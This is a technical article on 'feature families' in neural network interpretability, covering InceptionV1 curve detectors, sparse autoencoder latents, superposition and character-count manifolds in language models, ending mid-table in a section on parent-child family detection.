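# Feature Families in Neural Networks: From Curve Detectors to Sparse Autoencoder Latents

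## Two meanings of "feature family"

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which properties of an input a trained neural network represents and how its weights compute one property from another. A large network represents far too many properties to study one at a time, so researchers sort them into groups. "Feature family" is a common name for such a group, and it has two meanings that developed in different parts of the field.

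The older meaning comes from work on InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons. One of its early layers has ten neurons that detect curves, each at a different orientation. Together they form a family of variants, which are units that detect the same thing at different values of a property such as orientation, hue or count.

In the newer meaning, a feature family is a parent-child family, made up of a broad feature and narrower ones under it. This meaning comes from work with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small auxiliary networks that rebuild another network's activations from a few active units, called latents, out of a large set. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on numerical representations of astronomy abstracts. The largest of the three SAEs they studied most closely has a broad parent latent for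 periodicity and narrower child latents, including one for quasi-periodic oscillations in blazars (galaxies with a jet pointing at Earth).

The difference is logical, because no variant implies another. Being a curve at one orientation does not make something a curve at another. Neighbouring variants may still be active together. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes latents for Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku that track how many characters the current line of text contains. One fires between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. Both are active at 50 characters, but only the first is active at 40 and only the second at 60.

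A child feature, by contrast, implies its parent. Every paper on quasi-periodic oscillations in blazars is about something periodic, but many papers about periodic things never mention blazars. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes an autoencoder for such hierarchies, compares the relation to inheritance in object-oriented programming, since the parent must be active whenever the child is.

This condition alone is not enough to identify families. A latent that fires on nearly everything would pass as the parent of nearly everything. *Tree SAE* reports a subtler failure, in which a supposed child fired only where the supposed parent was faintly active, on texts with no meaningful connection to the parent's concept. It is also safer to treat the condition as necessary for concepts than for latents, because a parent latent can fail to fire on cases that a child latent covers. Chanin, Wilken-Smith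 and colleagues (2024) named this fault feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*.

### Neurons, features and superposition

A neuron is one unit of the network. In a convolutional network such as InceptionV1, it is one channel, which applies the same small detector at every position in the image. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations, meaning a pattern across neurons that grows stronger as the property does. In the simplest case, the direction runs along a single neuron, so the neuron can stand for the feature. Early work on vision relied on this correspondence.

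Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. If there are more features than dimensions, some of their directions must overlap, so reading one feature also picks up interference from others.

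A worked example in a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, shows why a network might accept this. Two features, each either present (1) or absent (0), share a single dimension in opposite directions, so that the stored value is $h = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder reads a positive $h$ as the first feature and a negative $h$ as the second. It goes wrong only when both are present and cancel to zero. If each feature occurs independently with probability $p$, that happens on a fraction $p^2$ of inputs, and the decoder recovers this share of each feature's variance:

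$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The share is zero at $p = 0.5$ and about 95% at $p = 0.05$. The best purely linear decoder gets exactly half, however rare the features are. Superposition therefore works well for rare features if the decoder is nonlinear.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though. If two features each lie along a different neuron, rotating both directions together by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features. But as Shi and colleagues point out, the directions remain perpendicular, so the features do not interfere with each other.

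Bricken and colleagues found another cause of the same result when they trained models so sparse that superposition could not occur. Suppose a network has one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two, the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so training favors a neuron that responds to two features. After these experiments, the team stopped trying to design language models whose neurons each respond to one feature and began decomposing the activations of ordinary models instead.

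For families this matters a good deal. Anyone who sorts polysemantic neurons into families is sorting mixtures.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Bricken and colleagues took a one-layer language model with 512 neurons in its middle layer and trained SAEs on 8 billion samples of that layer's activations, with anything from 512 to 131,072 latents. Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the vector of neuron activations on one token. An encoder computes how active each latent $i$ is:

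$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big)_i$$

Here $W_e$ is a matrix of learned weights, $\mathbf{b}_d$ and $\mathbf{b}_e$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets a latent be fully off. The decoder then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

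The vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, what that latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Its length is fixed at one; otherwise the autoencoder could dodge the penalty below by shrinking its activations and stretching its directions. Training minimises a loss with two parts, which in simplified form is:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(\mathbf{x})|$$

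The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes latent activity, with a strength set by $\lambda$, and drives most latents to zero on any given input.

Without the sparsity penalty, an autoencoder with at least as many latents as neurons could copy its input by mirroring the neurons one for one, and the reconstruction error would give no reason to prefer a better solution. Thousands of latent activations also can't, in general, be determined uniquely from 512 numbers unless we assume that nearly all of them are zero. Bricken and colleagues argue that this assumption is realistic because most properties are absent most of the time. Arabic script, for example, accounts for 0.13% of the tokens in their training data.

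The team found a latent for Arabic script, which makes up 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires. Setting the latent to zero makes the model worse at predicting Arabic text. A second model, trained from a different random start, has a latent whose activity correlates with the first one's at 0.91. This is decent evidence that this latent matches a feature of the network, but it does not show that latents in general do. The team took no position on whether networks are really composed of features or features are a convenient description after the fact. Shi and colleagues relay a more troubling finding, that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

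Later SAEs often enforce sparsity differently. O'Neill and colleagues keep only the $k$ largest activations on each input and set the rest to zero, because a penalty on activity also shrinks the remaining activations below their true size. They add a third term to the loss to revive latents that have stopped firing.

Either way, sparsity discourages parent-child families more than families of variants. Only one or two variants are active at a time, but a parent and its child are active together by definition, so the autoencoder uses two latents on inputs where a single latent combining them might be enough.

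### How the term travelled

In 2020 the online journal Distill opened its Circuits thread, a series of short articles by researchers who proposed to study InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. The thread's introduction suggests "small families of features" as a natural subject for a paper and calls the curve detectors a "neuron family".

One of the first articles surveyed all 1,056 neurons in the network's first five layers and sorted them into what it called "neuron families", or in places "feature families". The researchers had noticed that a dozen neurons would often detect the same thing in different orientations or colours, and that the same families seemed to recur in other vision models. To classify a neuron, they looked at synthetic and real images that excite it, and at its strongest connections to the layers before and after. They studied some neurons in enough depth to fill an article,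 and others for only a few minutes.

The authors called the families "ad-hoc, human defined collections" of features that seem similar in some way. They suspected that some families were "real", but many others were categories of convenience or ones in which they had little confidence. The fifth layer also had many units that fit no neat category. Their model was Mendeleev, who, according to legend, arranged the elements into a periodic table by shuffling cards before anyone had a theory to explain it. Their main aim was to help researchers navigate the features.

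They closed by asking whether the families reflect fundamental clusters or a somewhat arbitrary taxonomy that is useful to humans. They also asked why features form families at all, to what extent the same families appear across models, and whether later layers allow a similar classification.

The survey used "family" more loosely than "variants of one thing" suggests, since any sort of resemblance could make a family. But it did not use the word for parents and children, even where the network has something close to them. Neurons in the first layer called Gabor filters detect an edge at a particular position, with light on a particular side. "Complex Gabor" neurons in the second layer are excited by several of these with similar orientations, so they respond to the edge more or less wherever it lies and whichever side is light. A complex Gabor neuron is therefore roughly like a parent, with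 the Gabor filters that excite it as its children. The survey put the complex Gabors in a family of their own and treated the link between the layers as a circuit.

*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) defined feature families more precisely and gave them a larger role. Chris Olah had worked on the Circuits thread and was by then at Anthropic. The note discusses families alongside equivariance (the property that transforming the input changes the activations in a matching, predictable way) and defines them as groups of analogous features "parameterized by some variable". In simple cases, the variable is orientation, scale or hue. Olah also includes more abstract families, such as features for prominent people or for emotions.

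Feature families matter, the argument goes, because they could make a large set of features understandable. The space of possible activations grows exponentially with the size of a network, so nobody can understand it point by point. Breaking it into features that can be studied separately addresses this problem, but a large language model may have too many features for anyone to study them all. The features themselves then need to be organised, and families are the simplest way to do so. People can understand a database with millions of entries if they know its columns, and the same might be true of a network. If a model had a feature for each of a thousand words in each of ten languages, a reader who knew the two variables, word and language, could learn one pattern instead of 10,000 separate features.

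That example has some basis in earlier work at Anthropic, which found neurons in language models for "token X in language Y". Olah takes these neurons as a sign that families exist in language models, at least in some cases. Some evidence from vision also hints that families are more than categories people impose. In vision networks whose layers divide into separate branches, neurons of the same family tend to gather in the same branch, even though the networks weren't designed to group them. The effect breaks down in later layers, probably because of superposition. Olah calls the whole essay extremely speculative. Most of its evidence concerns vision, and what it says about language models is mostly a hope.

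Later in 2023, the word appeared in a different setting. Bricken and colleagues mostly use the term "feature splitting", in which several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace one latent in a smaller one. An online copy of their summary of results, headed *Towards Monosemanticity Decomposing Language Models With Dictionary Learning*, also describes features that "naturally fit together into families" as the autoencoder grows. In its example, one latent for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) becomes three. This is close to the second sense, but the original latent and the three that replace it belong to different autoencoders, so the passage does not describe a parent that is active alongside its children.

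In 2024, O'Neill and colleagues introduced "feature families" as groups within a single SAE, each with a parent that fires often and several children that fire more rarely. They kept "feature splitting" for comparisons between SAEs of different sizes. Their periodicity latents are therefore primarily an example of splitting, because they traced them across three autoencoders. One group they do call a family is "Machine Learning", found in an SAE trained on astronomy abstracts, which includes latents for transformers, Gaussian processes and regression analysis. A workshop version, *Sparse Autoencoders for Dense Text Embeddings Reveal Hierarchical Feature Sub-Structure* (Ye, O'Neill and colleagues, 2024), only suggests that such families exist.

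The longer paper's reference list includes neither the vision survey nor Olah's note, so the group may well have come up with the phrase independently. The paper's families also depend on the method for both their units and their grouping. In InceptionV1, people grouped neurons that were already in the network, but here the units themselves come from an autoencoder.

Anthropic later returned to the first sense. In their line-break study, which first appeared in October 2025, Gurnee and colleagues use "feature families" for sets of latents that divide up a continuous quantity, such as the ten for character count, and compare them to curve detectors. These latents come from a relative of the SAE, so readers can't tell the two senses apart by whether the term refers to neurons or latents. Gurnee and colleagues mention hierarchical representations separately, as another possible way to simplify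 an explanation.

Other work still uses the parent-child sense. In *HiPACE*, Zhang (2026) describes a "family direction" shared by fruit and its children apple, banana and pear. Zhang takes the test families from WordNet, a database in which lexicographers arranged English words by kind, and looks for traces of that hierarchy in the decoder directions.

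## Families of variants: tests with controlled inputs

Researchers can test whether features form a family of variants by changing the property that distinguishes its members and holding everything else fixed. Activity should pass from one member to the next. The test also shows which values each member responds to and whether the members together cover the whole range. Researchers can also change the network's activations instead of its input to find out whether the network uses the family.

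### The ten curve detectors

Curves suit this kind of test because they are easy to draw at any angle and size. In 2020, researchers on the Circuits thread spent months studying the ten curve neurons in mixed3b, the fifth layer of InceptionV1. The network was trained only to classify photographs, so nothing required it to have curve neurons.

The researchers looked most closely at one neuron, 3b:379. One of them sorted over 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. The categories were curves in the neuron's preferred orientation, imperfect curves, curves more than 45 degrees from that orientation, and images with no curve. The labels matched the activations well, and the images that activated the neuron strongly mostly showed curves.

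But 3b:379 does not fire in 89% of cases, and it usually fires weakly in the rest. The researchers therefore weighted each activation level by its size and frequency to get its share of the neuron's expected activation. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. When they traced activations back through the previous layer, they often found a faint curve that the labeller had missed. They may well be right, but an explanation like this could excuse many failures, and the tests with controlled inputs are more convincing.

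In one test, the researchers rotated natural images that activated a curve neuron. A tuning curve plots a neuron's response against the value of some property, in this case orientation. Each neuron's tuning curve was a bump around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron stopped firing, another started.

The researchers also drew curves from scratch, varying orientation and radius separately. Some of these drawings activated a neuron by up to 24 standard deviations more than the average image did. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. Straight edges at the right angle also produced a weak response, so the neurons might have been detecting any shape with the right orientation. To check, the researchers drew sharp corners and gradually rounded them. The response grew as the corners became more like curves.

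The drawings also exposed flaws. Barely perceptible changes in orientation or curvature could shift an activation by several standard deviations. The ten neurons also left two large gaps in orientation and some smaller ones. "Double curve" neurons, which each respond to curves at two orientations, partly filled these gaps. The family was therefore incomplete, at least if each member must be a neuron that detects one kind of curve.

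### Equivariance in features and weights

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, described the pattern mathematically as equivariance:

$$f(gx) = g\,f(x)$$

Here $x$ is an image patch, $f(x)$ lists the activations of the ten curve neurons, and $g$ is a rotation. The left-hand side gives the neurons' activations on the rotated patch. On the right-hand side, the neurons respond to the original patch, and $g$ then reorders the list so that each activation moves to the neuron for the rotated orientation. If the ten neurons were evenly spaced in orientation, a rotation of 36 degrees would move every activation along by one neuron. Because the real neurons have gaps between them, the equation holds only approximately.

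A convolutional network has this property for shifts of the image by design, since it applies the same detector at every position. InceptionV1 isn't designed to have it for rotation, hue or reflection, but Olah and colleagues found many neurons in it that are rotated, recoloured or mirrored copies of one another. A line looks the same after half a turn, so line detectors repeat every 180 degrees. Colour contrast detectors respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other, so shifting the hue by 180 degrees has the same effect as rotating the image by 180 degrees. Other families fit the definition only loosely. The network has detectors for short-snouted and long-snouted dogs, but no simple operation on an image turns one kind of dog into the other.

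If rotated neurons really do the same job, the weights between them should rotate as well:

$$W_{a \to b} = W_{T(a) \to T(b)}$$

This means that the weight from neuron $a$ to neuron $b$ equals the weight between their transformed versions. Olah and colleagues showed this for four curve orientations, 90 degrees apart, in two successive layers. Each later neuron is excited by the earlier neuron with the same orientation and inhibited by the one with the opposite orientation. The spatial pattern of the weights rotates with the curve's orientation. The researchers chose these four orientations because the weights were especially clean, so the example illustrates the principle better than it shows how common the pattern is.

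*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) gives further evidence for this reading of the weights. It used the same ideas to build curve neurons by hand, and these responded to drawn curves much as the learned ones did, across a range of radii and orientations.

Olah and colleagues also trained a new network, loosely based on InceptionV1, in which they forced half the neurons to come in 16 rotated copies. The design guaranteed the copies, so their existence is not evidence, but it did not determine what they would detect. In the layer corresponding to mixed3b, the network learned counterparts of several large families from InceptionV1, including those for curves, object boundaries and oriented fur. The network classified images very badly because nobody had tuned it, and the researchers judged the similarity by looking at the features. Still, they had predicted which features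 would form and could have been wrong.

### Dictionary features for curves

Gaps and double-curve neurons are roughly what superposition would produce if some curve features were spread over several neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) looked for such features by training SAEs on the network's five early layers and testing the latents with the same kind of drawn curves. In mixed3b, some latents closely matched the known neurons, and others responded at orientations that no single neuron covered.

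One double-curve neuron, number 359, split mainly into three latents. Two detected one curve each, but the third still detected both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the double-curve latent fell and the maximum activations of the two single-curve latents rose. This supports the idea that the neuron mixes two features, and it also shows that the penalty partly determines how the members of a family appear. Gorton calls the work a very early report and gives examples without measuring how typical they are.

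The second project tried to find whole families automatically. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that rebuilds several sets of activations at once, often from different layers. The version that Gorton (2024) introduced in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* rebuilds the activations for 32 versions of an image, at 16 rotations with and without a mirror flip. It gets only the activations for the original image as input. Each latent's decoder vector therefore has 32 blocks, one for each version, and shuffling the blocks has the same effect as rotating or flipping the feature. Gorton scores the similarity of two latents by trying every shuffle and keeping the best match:

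$$S_{ij} = \max_{g \in G} \cos\big(\mathbf{d}_i,\ g(\mathbf{d}_j)\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ and $\mathbf{d}_j$ are the decoder vectors, $G$ is the set of rotations and reflections, and the cosine measures how closely two vectors point the same way. Two curve detectors at different angles may have a low ordinary cosine similarity, but they score highly on this measure because some rotation turns one into the other.

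When Gorton plotted the latents of mixed3b by this measure, they formed clusters that largely matched the families people had sorted by hand. A standard SAE produced much blurrier boundaries between families. But Gorton compared the standard SAE's latents by ordinary cosine similarity, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the training and how much from the measure. The evidence also comes from one layer, and Gorton judged the clusters by eye.

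A group crosscoder needs another block for every transformation it covers. Erdogan and Lucic (2025) point out in *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability* that the sparsest solution for an ordinary SAE has a separate latent for every transformed version of a feature. To describe the transformation itself instead, they trained small autoencoders on synthetic images of shapes and looked for one matrix that would turn the activations for an image into the activations for the same image rotated by 90 degrees. A single matrix explained more than 98% of the variance in the rotated activations. At least in this simple setting, a researcher could replace four rotated versions of a feature with one version and a rule for rotating it.

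### Counting characters in a line

Gurnee and colleagues found a similar rule in a language model. To predict the next token in text with a fixed line width, a model has to detect when the line is full. Its input tokens don't directly indicate how many characters they contain, so the model has to compute the count. To study this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

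Averaging each latent's activity at every character count revealed the ten character-count latents. Their tuning curves are smooth, overlapping hills that together cover the line. The curves get wider as the count rises, much as people and animals distinguish large numbers less finely than small ones.

The team then averaged the activations for each of the 150 counts, without using the latents. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between these averages. Within those dimensions, the averages lie in order of count along a twisting curve. This curve is a feature manifold, a curve or surface in activation space along which a network represents a continuous quantity. The ten latents mark points along it, and mixtures of neighbouring latents approximate the stretches between those points, though the approximation has slight kinks near each latent.

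A curve through several dimensions is a sensible compromise between placing all 150 values along one straight line and giving each value its own dimension. On a line, either neighbouring values would be too close to distinguish or the largest would need very large activations. Separate dimensions would use up too much space.

Two experiments tested whether the model uses the representation. In the first, the team removed the character-count dimensions from the activations in an early layer. This had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In the second, they took a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long and replaced the average activation for that count with the average for another count. Modifying only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. This is much stronger evidence than tuning curves alone, because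 a latent could follow the count without affecting the output.

Part of the mechanism lies in attention heads, which move information from one token to another. Certain heads compare the current count with the width of earlier lines, which the model represents on a similar curve. Their weights rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Each such head then responds to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the width. Several heads use different offsets between count and width, and together they give a precise estimate of the space left.

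In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari tracked the same kind of curve as it formed in a small model trained to predict line breaks. The curve emerged suddenly, as the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Removing the character-count dimensions had no effect early in training but did increasing damage as the curve formed.

### Are the members or the manifold the real unit?

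Both experiments by Gurnee and colleagues acted on the six dimensions as a whole. The results would have been the same however an autoencoder had divided those dimensions into latents, so they are more direct evidence for the manifold than for its ten member latents. The rotation in the attention heads also supports the manifold description. The team could describe it as a long list of interactions between individual latents, but one rotation of a curve is far simpler. They call the extra difficulty of the longer description a "complexity tax". They consider both descriptions valid accounts of the same object.

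Autoencoders of different sizes also found latents with very similar ranges, which suggests that the division into individual latents is more than an accident of one training run. The team suspects that the start of the line gives the latents a natural reference point. But they also found some feature splitting. Of three latents that fire between about 20 and 45 characters, one fires at all line widths, one fires more on wide lines, and one fires more when the count is close to the end of the line.

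Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) suggested a way to tell a manifold from a set of separate features. Finding that a model represents midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday would be evidence of a continuous representation. The character count passes a version of this test, because most of its 150 values lie between the peaks of the ten latents and still fall in order along the curve.

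For other concepts, the division into latents looks much less natural. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, and studied how the SAEs represented concepts such as years, colours and days of the week. An SAE could represent a manifold with a few latents that are active together everywhere on it, or with many latents that each cover a small region. The SAEs did something in between. They used more latents than the manifold's dimensions required, and the latents had redundant, overlapping ranges. For years, some latents fired on every tenth year, following the last digit, while others followed the decade. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that only the whole group of latents is meaningful.

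They also moved the model's activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, and its predictions changed smoothly. This shows that the representation affects the output, but it is weaker evidence for a continuous manifold, since mixing two separate features could have the same effect.

*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) reports a similar test of the curve detectors, applying block-sparse featurizers to InceptionV1. Each unit in this method can span several dimensions instead of a single direction. Neurons and SAE latents each respond to a narrow wedge of orientations, but a single block covers the full circle, which makes the ten detectors look like pieces of one feature. But the result also depends on the method, since each method tends to find the kind of unit its design allows, and an SAE latent can only be a direction while a block can represent a whole curve.

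### Where the pattern appears in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeats much of the line-break study on several families of open-weight models. Publicly available SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B contain latents with hill-shaped responses to character position, and the peaks are spread over almost the whole line. The pattern is much less clean in GPT-2, whose versions predict only 12% to 20% of line breaks correctly. Size alone doesn't explain this, because Pythia-410m is smaller than the largest GPT-2 and gets 64% right. T-Tech suspects that training data matters more.

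T-Tech's evidence has two weaknesses. The group did not alter the models' activations, so it cannot say whether the models use these latents. It also wrapped all of its text at 150 characters. With a fixed width, the number of characters so far in a line and the number remaining always add up to about the same total, so the test cannot distinguish a latent that tracks one from a latent that tracks the other. Gurnee and colleagues could distinguish them because they varied the width.

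The results are more mixed for other ordered quantities. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, tested bracket nesting depth, code indentation, the positions of table cells, and the size of numbers. For the two Gemma 2 models, they took the 20 SAE latents whose activity varied most with each quantity and counted how many were selective. They called a latent selective if its peak activity was more than three times its average.

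| Quantity | Dimensions for 90% of variation between averages | Selective latents out of 20 (2B model, 9B model) | Latents that steadily rise or fall (2B, 9B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 1 | 15, 9 | 4, 5 |
| Indentation | 2–3 | 7, 8 | 4, 4 |
| Table row | 3–4 | 8, 10 | 2, 1 |
| Size of number | 4–5 | 12, 10 | 0, 0 |

Bassi and Tomar report clean tiling for bracket depth. Tiling was weak for indentation and table rows, where latents mostly picked out the first value, and they found no orderly family for the size of numbers. The better evidence for this last result is that the tuning curves for numbers are erratic, with no clear order in the underlying activations. The counts don't establish it by themselves, since in the 9B model numbers have more selective latents than brackets do. The lack of latents that steadily rise or fall isn't decisive either, because the ten curve neurons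 would also score zero on that measure.

Even the bracket result calls for some caution. Of the three latents that Bassi and Tomar plot, one detects depth zero, one rises steadily with depth, and one peaks at the greatest depth. These cover depth much more sparsely than the curve neurons cover orientation. A linear probe, a simple model trained to read a value from the activations, got bracket depth right at least 99% of the time on its training data but only 53% to 57% of the time on new data.

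They suggest that clean manifolds appear when the token itself indicates the value. This can't be a general requirement, because Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count depends on all the text since the last line break. Gurnee and colleagues also found families for table rows in Haiku, so the weak result in Gemma may have more to do with the model or the SAE than with tables.

For each quantity, Bassi and Tomar replaced the values of three dimensions with those from a token with a different label. This lowered the probes' accuracy by 26 to 83 percentage points for every quantity except the size of numbers, while swapping random dimensions lowered it by at most one point. The information is therefore concentrated in those dimensions, but the test did not measure whether the swap changed the model's output.

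### Finding out what to vary

Researchers have to guess which properties to vary before they run an experiment with controlled inputs. A researcher who never rotates an image won't discover a rotational family, and covering every orientation doesn't test a property that the drawings held constant. Olah and colleagues had to examine neurons by hand to find their families. Gorton's group crosscoder automates the sorting, but someone still has to choose the transformations first. Rotation and reflection are obvious choices for images, but most properties of text have no ready-made transformation like these.

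The line-break team ran into this problem. They began with probes and made little progress, partly because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a blend of current position and line width. The latents gave them better guesses about what the model represents, but dozens seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and the team needed synthetic text to tell them apart. T-Tech likewise found that automatically written descriptions of its position latents often missed what the latents did.

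Bhalla and colleagues tried to find families without choosing a property in advance. They measured which latents tend to fire together and which tend to exclude each other, after adjusting for how often each one fires. Latents that share a manifold should show one pattern or the other. In a small test with three latents each for colours, days and temperature, this method separated the groups clearly, but grouping latents by the similarity of their decoder directions did not. On a whole SAE, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one the team had not been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing. They regard the method as a workaround, because many latents respond to more than one thing and blur the groups.

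## Parent-child families: patterns in trained autoencoders

No simple operation on an input turns a broad feature into a narrower one the way rotation turns one curve into another. Researchers have therefore looked for parent-child families mainly by comparing the latents of trained SAEs, either across SAEs of different sizes or within a single SAE.

### Feature splitting

In feature splitting, narrower latents in a larger SAE replace a broad latent from a smaller one. In the base64 example from Bricken and colleagues, the single latent came from an SAE with 512 latents and seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. The three narrower latents came from an SAE with 4,096 latents, and an SAE with 16,384 had many more.

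The researchers could not at first see why there were three base64 latents, since all three predicted plausible base64 tokens. One fires mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into single tokens, so one digit token rarely follows another, and the digit latent therefore gives digits much less support as the next token. The third latent fires on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. After noticing a token that decodes to six spaces, the researchers decoded the top examples for all three latents and found readable text only in the third latent's examples. They had not been looking for this distinction, so they are unlikely to have read it into the model.

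Narrower latents can also have narrower effects. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose makes words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. A larger SAE has a more specific latent for "the" in machine-learning text, which makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely.

To trace such refinements, the team measured how similar two latents' activations were on the tokens where the first fired, then on the tokens where the second fired, and kept the higher score. They linked pairs that scored above about 0.4. Starting from three latents for technical writing, they found that latents merged as well as split in larger SAEs, which made the structure "more complex than a tree".

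Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an SAE with unlimited latents would return an idealized set of features. Many of these would form tight clusters, because features with similar effects on the output have similar directions. A small SAE would cover each cluster with a few broad latents, summarizing the model. The exact number of latents in an SAE would then matter less.

The team also saw reasons for doubt. If some features are really manifolds, there may be no unique finite list of directions, which might explain why splitting continues. The sparsity penalty could also produce narrow latents by itself. Even if a network represents "the" and "physics" separately, an SAE uses one fewer active unit by giving "the" in physics its own latent. But Bricken and colleagues suspected that the network does represent some of these combinations, because doing so allows sharper predictions.

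*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) presents a mathematical theory relevant to this conjecture. It predicts that sufficiently large SAEs recover both parents and children, so parents that disappear as an SAE grows should return as it grows further. The proof for hierarchies assumes, among other things, that exactly one child is active at a time. Even under these assumptions, solutions can differ in their feature directions, though they agree on when each feature is active.

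Splitting also occurs in much larger models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One latent for San Francisco in the smallest SAE became two in the next and eleven in the largest. The larger SAEs also had earthquake latents with no apparent predecessor in the smallest, so enlarging an SAE adds new subjects as well as dividing old ones.

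Whether a concept gets a latent depends heavily on how often it appears in the training text. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with around a billion working latents. Their largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all. A child may therefore be missing from an SAE because its concept is rare.

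### Finding families within one autoencoder

O'Neill and colleagues studied splitting by matching each latent in a larger SAE to the latent in a smaller one with the most similar decoder direction. This method always produces a match, even for a latent with no real predecessor. For example, latents for Lyman Break Galaxies (LBGs) and Lemaître-Tolman-Bondi (LTB) cosmological models both matched a latent for Luminous Blue Variables (LBVs), which are stars. The researchers suspect that the similar acronyms caused these matches.

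For families, which lie within a single SAE, they used a procedure based on which latents are active on the same abstracts:

1. Keep only latents with reliable labels. One language model labels each latent from the abstracts that activate it most, and another uses the label to predict the latent's activity on six abstracts. The predictions must score at least 0.8 on two measures, F1 and Pearson correlation.
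2. For each pair of latents, count the abstracts on which both are active.
3. Divide this count by the number of abstracts on which one of them is active.
4. Drop values below 0.1.
5. Build a maximum spanning tree, which connects the latents through the strongest available links without forming a loop.
6. Point each link from the more frequent latent to the rarer one. Start from the latents that no link points to and follow the links to collect each family.
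7. Remove the parents and rebuild the tree, for three rounds in total. Merge duplicates, meaning families whose shared members make up more than 60% of their combined membership.

Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the third step is:

$$C^{\text{norm}}_{ij} = \frac{C_{ij}}{f_i}$$

Here $C_{ij}$ is the number of abstracts on which latents $i$ and $j$ are both active, and $f_i$ is the number on which $i$ is active.

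In an invented example, a parent is active on 100 documents. Child A is active on 30 of these and child B on 20, and the children share one document. Neither child is active outside the parent's 100 documents.

| Pair | Shared documents | Divided by the first latent's total | Divided by the second latent's total | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and A | 30 | 0.30 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Parent and B | 20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | Yes |
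| A and B | 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 | No |

The two surviving links already form a tree. Both point away from the parent because it is the most frequent latent. The search returns one family of three latents. Removing the parent leaves A and B unconnected, so the next round finds no new families.

The choice of denominator makes no difference here, but it can for children that are rarely active. If a third child were active on only five documents, all of them among the parent's, its link would score 0.05 using the parent's total as the denominator or 1.00 using the child's.

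The threshold is also much looser than the definition of a child as a latent that implies its parent. Suppose one latent is active on 100 documents and another on 90, with 12 in common. Their link scores at least 0.12 whichever latent's total is the denominator, so it passes the threshold. If the link enters the tree, the second latent becomes a child of the first, even though the first is inactive on 78 of the second's 90 documents. The procedure also arranges any linked latents as a tree, whether or not their real relations are tree-shaped.

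### What the procedure found

O'Neill and colleagues applied this to SAEs trained on an OpenAI model's embeddings, or numerical representations, of about 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 machine-learning abstracts. To test each family, they had GPT-4o write one description covering all the members and use it to predict which abstracts would activate the family. A family counted as clean if these predictions scored at least 0.8 on both measures.

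The team also calculated the ratio of how often children occur with their parent to how often they occur with one another. In the invented example, a child shares an average of 25 documents with the parent and one with the other child, so the ratio is 25.

| Abstracts | Latents in SAE | Median family size | Median parent-child ratio | Latents in clean families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 3,072 | 6 | 10.99 | 36% |
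| Astronomy | 6,144 | 6 | 11.75 | 31% |
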